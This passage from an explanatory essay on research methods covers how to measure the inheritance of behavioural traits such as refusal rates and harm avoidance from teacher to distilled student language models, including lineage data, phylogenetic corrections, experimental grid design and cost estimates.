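Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, is by far the largest source of model pairs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models there and linked each fine-tuned model to the model it was tuned from. The "parent" in each link supplies the starting weights, so it corresponds to a student's base model rather than to the teacher it is distilled from.

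The traits are also information that uploaders enter about their models, not measured behavior. The license changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child links, mostly from restrictive commercial licenses to permissive ones, whereas random copying errors would go in both directions about equally often. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted toward English only. Tasks changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering, from processing raw inputs through translating and generating text to classification. In the Price equation, these traits have a large transmission term with a consistent direction, like the songs that learners kept simplifying in Nettle's simulations.

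Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. That sounds odd, but a regression line predicts it whenever all children shift the same way. Let D be the average difference between a parent and its children, and σ the standard deviation of the children around their own average. Then

mean squared difference, parent and child = D² + σ²

mean squared difference, two siblings = 2σ²

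Sibling students are more like each other than like their teacher if D is larger than σ. For example, if a teacher refuses 50% of requests and its students average 35% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a student typically differs from its teacher by about 16 points and from another student by about 7. So even if R1's students closely resembled each other, that would not show that they resemble R1.

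### Inferring relatives from their output

When the records are missing, a model's text can help to identify its relatives. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. An unfinished piece of text plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations are its variants. They gave each model 128 unfinished texts, sampled 32 continuations of each, and calculated

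similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which two models produced a given continuation, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. Identical frequencies give 1, and no overlap gives 0. A standard tree-building algorithm then turned the similarities into a family tree. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose real history is public, the tree had the correct branches. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method largely sorted models into their known families.

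However, it can't show why two models are alike. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models come from different developers but ended up close together, probably because all three were trained on versions of the same web crawl. Inferring relatedness from what models write and then testing whether related models behave alike would also be partly circular.

### Why relatives count for less

Yax and colleagues also used their similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because models in the same family score alike, they tested each prediction on a family they had held out entirely. A regression of students on teachers needs similar care. Its usual standard error assumes independent residuals, but students that share a base or a developer will often fall on the same side of the regression line.

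If n related models have residuals with a correlation of r between any two, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated models. Twenty Qwen students with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 unrelated ones, and adding 20 more would barely change that.

Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare species. A correlation across 50 birds and 50 bats may reflect little more than one ancient difference between birds and bats. Their remedy, a phylogenetic correction, uses the family tree to decide how much each comparison should count. One version replaces the raw scores with differences between relatives. Whatever two close relatives share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Differences between distant relatives have had longer to accumulate by chance, so they get less weight:

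slope = Σ(ΔT × ΔS / v) / Σ(ΔT² / v)

ΔT is the difference between two teachers (or two averages of teachers), ΔS is the difference between the corresponding students, and v is the variance the tree predicts for such a difference.

The four invented pairs from the discussion of shared bases can be used to test the formula. Within each base, the teachers differ by 40 points and their students by 12. Between the two bases, the average teachers and the average students both differ by 40. If the four pairs shared no history, the relative variances would be 20 for each within-base difference and 10 for the between-base difference, and the formula would give a slope of 0.65, the same as ordinary regression. If pairs on the same base share nine tenths of their history, those variances become 2, 2 and 19, and the slope falls to 0.335, close to the correct 0.3.

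The ancestry of language models is a network rather than a tree, though, because a distilled student descends from its base through its weights and from its teacher through text. The teacher also has a base, which may be related to the student's. It is simpler to train the students oneself and pair bases with teachers so that the two are uncorrelated.

### A grid of students

In a purpose-trained grid, the experimenter trains a student from every base on every teacher's answers and repeats each combination with several random seeds. This is cross-fostering on a larger scale than Tang and Yen's harm avoidance experiment. The experimenter also trains a control student from each base. If the base can already chat, it can write the control student's training answers.

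A suitable model for the results is

student score = base effect + b × teacher score + teacher effect + base-by-teacher effect + seed noise

- The **base effect** is the score that the line predicts for a student on that base whose teacher scores zero. It combines the habits of the base with the effect of the training procedure. Comparing the control student with the untrained base gives an estimate of the second part.
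- The slope, **b**, is the heritability analog, averaged over the bases in the grid.
- The **teacher effect** covers whatever makes all of one teacher's students score higher or lower than its own score predicts.
- The **base-by-teacher effect** belongs to one combination. Tang and Yen's Mistral teachers, for instance, passed on about half of their difference in harm avoidance to Qwen2.5 students and almost none of it to Granite students.
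- **Seed noise** is the variation between students trained identically except for the random seed, plus the error in testing them.

This mixed-effects model estimates a separate value for b and for each base effect. It treats the teacher effects, base-by-teacher effects and seed noise as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. Repeating seeds separates seed noise from base-by-teacher effects, and using several bases separates base-by-teacher effects from teacher effects. Only more teachers can separate b from the teacher effects. With R1 as the only teacher, b times its score plus its teacher effect is a single constant, so adding students can't separate the two terms.

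Teacher effects can be sizable. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, compared three teachers of mathematics, science and programming by training the same Qwen model on answers from each. R1 scored 8 points higher than Alibaba's QwQ-32B on one science benchmark and 23 points higher on another. Yet students trained on QwQ's answers to mathematics questions averaged 44.2% across eight benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for R1's students. The results from the bear-loving teachers suggest that behavioral traits have teacher effects too.

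Subtracting the control student's score from the score of every student on the same base changes the base effects but not b. It does not remove the style shift that comes with a particular foreign teacher, so that shift becomes part of the teacher effect. It would be worth including both a modified and an unmodified version of some teachers so that this shift cancels.

The model also uses the same slope, b, for every base. Tang and colleagues' experiments with animal preferences suggest that the slope varies, since some language models picked up preferences much more readily than others. With enough teachers, the experimenter can fit a separate slope for each base.

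### Precision and cost

Suppose that the grid has I teachers, B bases and K seeds. The teachers' scores have a standard deviation of s. The teacher effects, base-by-teacher effects and seed noise have standard deviations of σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. The standard error of b is then

√(σ₁² + σ₂²/B + σ₃²/(BK)) / (s × √(I − 1))

More bases shrink the second term under the root, and more bases or seeds shrink the third. Nothing shrinks the first term, because all students of a teacher share its teacher effect. More test prompts reduce only the part of σ₃ that comes from testing. (They also make the teachers' scores more reliable, which reduces the flattening described earlier.)

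For a worked example, take σ₃ as 3.2 points, the figure from Tang and Yen's repeated runs, and suppose that σ₁ is 6, σ₂ is 4 and s is 15. With 10 teachers, 4 bases and 3 seeds, the standard error is

√(36 + 16/4 + 10.24/12) / (15 × 3) = 6.39 / 45 = 0.142

If the estimated slope is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.83, which is too wide to be of much use. With 40 teachers, the standard error is 0.068 and the interval narrows to between 0.36 and 0.64.

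The July 2026 replication of DeepMind's experiment used open models. In its distress experiment, generating a teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts cost about $3, and training a 9-billion-parameter student on them for one pass cost about $30. At those prices, grids of different shapes compare as follows, excluding the cost of control students and grading.

| Teachers | Bases | Seeds | Students | Standard error of b | Cost |
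|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 | 0.142 | $3,630 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 1,200 | 0.141 | $36,030 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.134 | $36,030 |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 480 | 0.068 | $14,520 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 120 | 0.071 | $3,720 |

Using ten times as many seeds costs over $32,000 more and improves almost nothing. The last row has as many students as the first but four times as many teachers, which halves the standard error for an extra $90. One seed per combination isn't enough to separate seed noise from base-by-teacher effects, but repeating a few combinations with different seeds would be.

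An experimenter who treated the 120 students in the first row as independent points would report a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.142. The interval for a slope of 0.5 would run from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the slope from a second experiment with ten new teachers would often fall outside it.

The example depends on σ₁, which nobody has measured properly. If teacher effects had a standard deviation of only 1 point, ten teachers would be enough to give a standard error of 0.054. A small pilot could estimate σ₁ before anyone trains the full grid.

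Controls for each combination of 4 bases and 3 seeds add 12 students, which cost about $360 in total. For some traits, grading may cost more than training. At 1,000 graded replies per model, the first grid and its controls require about 140,000 judgments. Larger students, or training that adjusts all of a student's weights, would also cost more. A grid of 480 students is still feasible, since Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to develop one training dataset.

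### Choosing the teachers

Tuned copies of one model are easy to make and can be spaced widely, which increases s. But as with Tang and Yen's teachers, the slope then describes only that kind of tuning. It describes distillation as developers practice it only if the teachers are a sample of the models that developers distill.

One could start by listing the teachers named in public datasets, technical reports and model descriptions, then group them by developer and draw several at random from each group. Drawing several from each group allows comparisons between related models. Having many groups matters for the same reason as having many teachers, because ten teachers from two developers may provide little more information than two teachers.

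Any list of this kind will include some teachers more often than others. Guha and colleagues describe R1 as the standard teacher for reasoning datasets, so a sample of datasets would include it many times. R1 should still enter the grid only once, with its popularity reflected in its number of students, because a second copy of R1 adds no information about b.

The sample should also include inconvenient teachers, such as the owl teachers that wrote few usable number sequences, because leaving them out makes the slope too steep if such teachers are common in practice. The student bases and training prompts should also come from real practice, which usually means large teachers, smaller students and many prompts about mathematics and programming.

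The same grid can include a few tuned copies. If their slope matches that of the sampled teachers, later experiments can rely more confidently on tuned copies, which take fewer resources.

### Counting each teacher's students

The Price equation also needs w, the number of students each teacher has. In the grid, every teacher has the same number of students by design, so the selection term is zero. The counts have to come from records of released models instead, including a zero for each candidate teacher that nobody used.

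Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lack information about their origins. Their method recovers missing links between models by comparing weights, since a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the model it started from. This would trace R1's Llama students to Llama but would not reveal that R1 taught them.

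Incomplete student counts don't bias the selection differential if the records miss the same share of every teacher's students. Suppose a teacher that refuses 80% of requests has 10 students and one that refuses 40% has 30. The teachers' average refusal rate is 60% if each is counted once and 50% if each is counted once per student, so the selection differential is −10 points. If the records contain only 4 and 12 of these students, it is still −10. But if they contain all 10 of the first teacher's students and only 12 of the second's, it shrinks to −1.8. This could easily happen if one developer requires students to carry its model's name and another forbids distillation.

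A useful record for each student would list the exact version of its teacher, its base model, the number of training examples, any later training and the release date. A student with several teachers can count as a fraction for each. If 70% of its text came from R1 and 30% from QwQ, it would add 0.7 to R1's count of students and 0.3 to QwQ's. Older teachers have had more time to accumulate students, so the counts should cover the same period after each teacher's release, such as the first twelve months.
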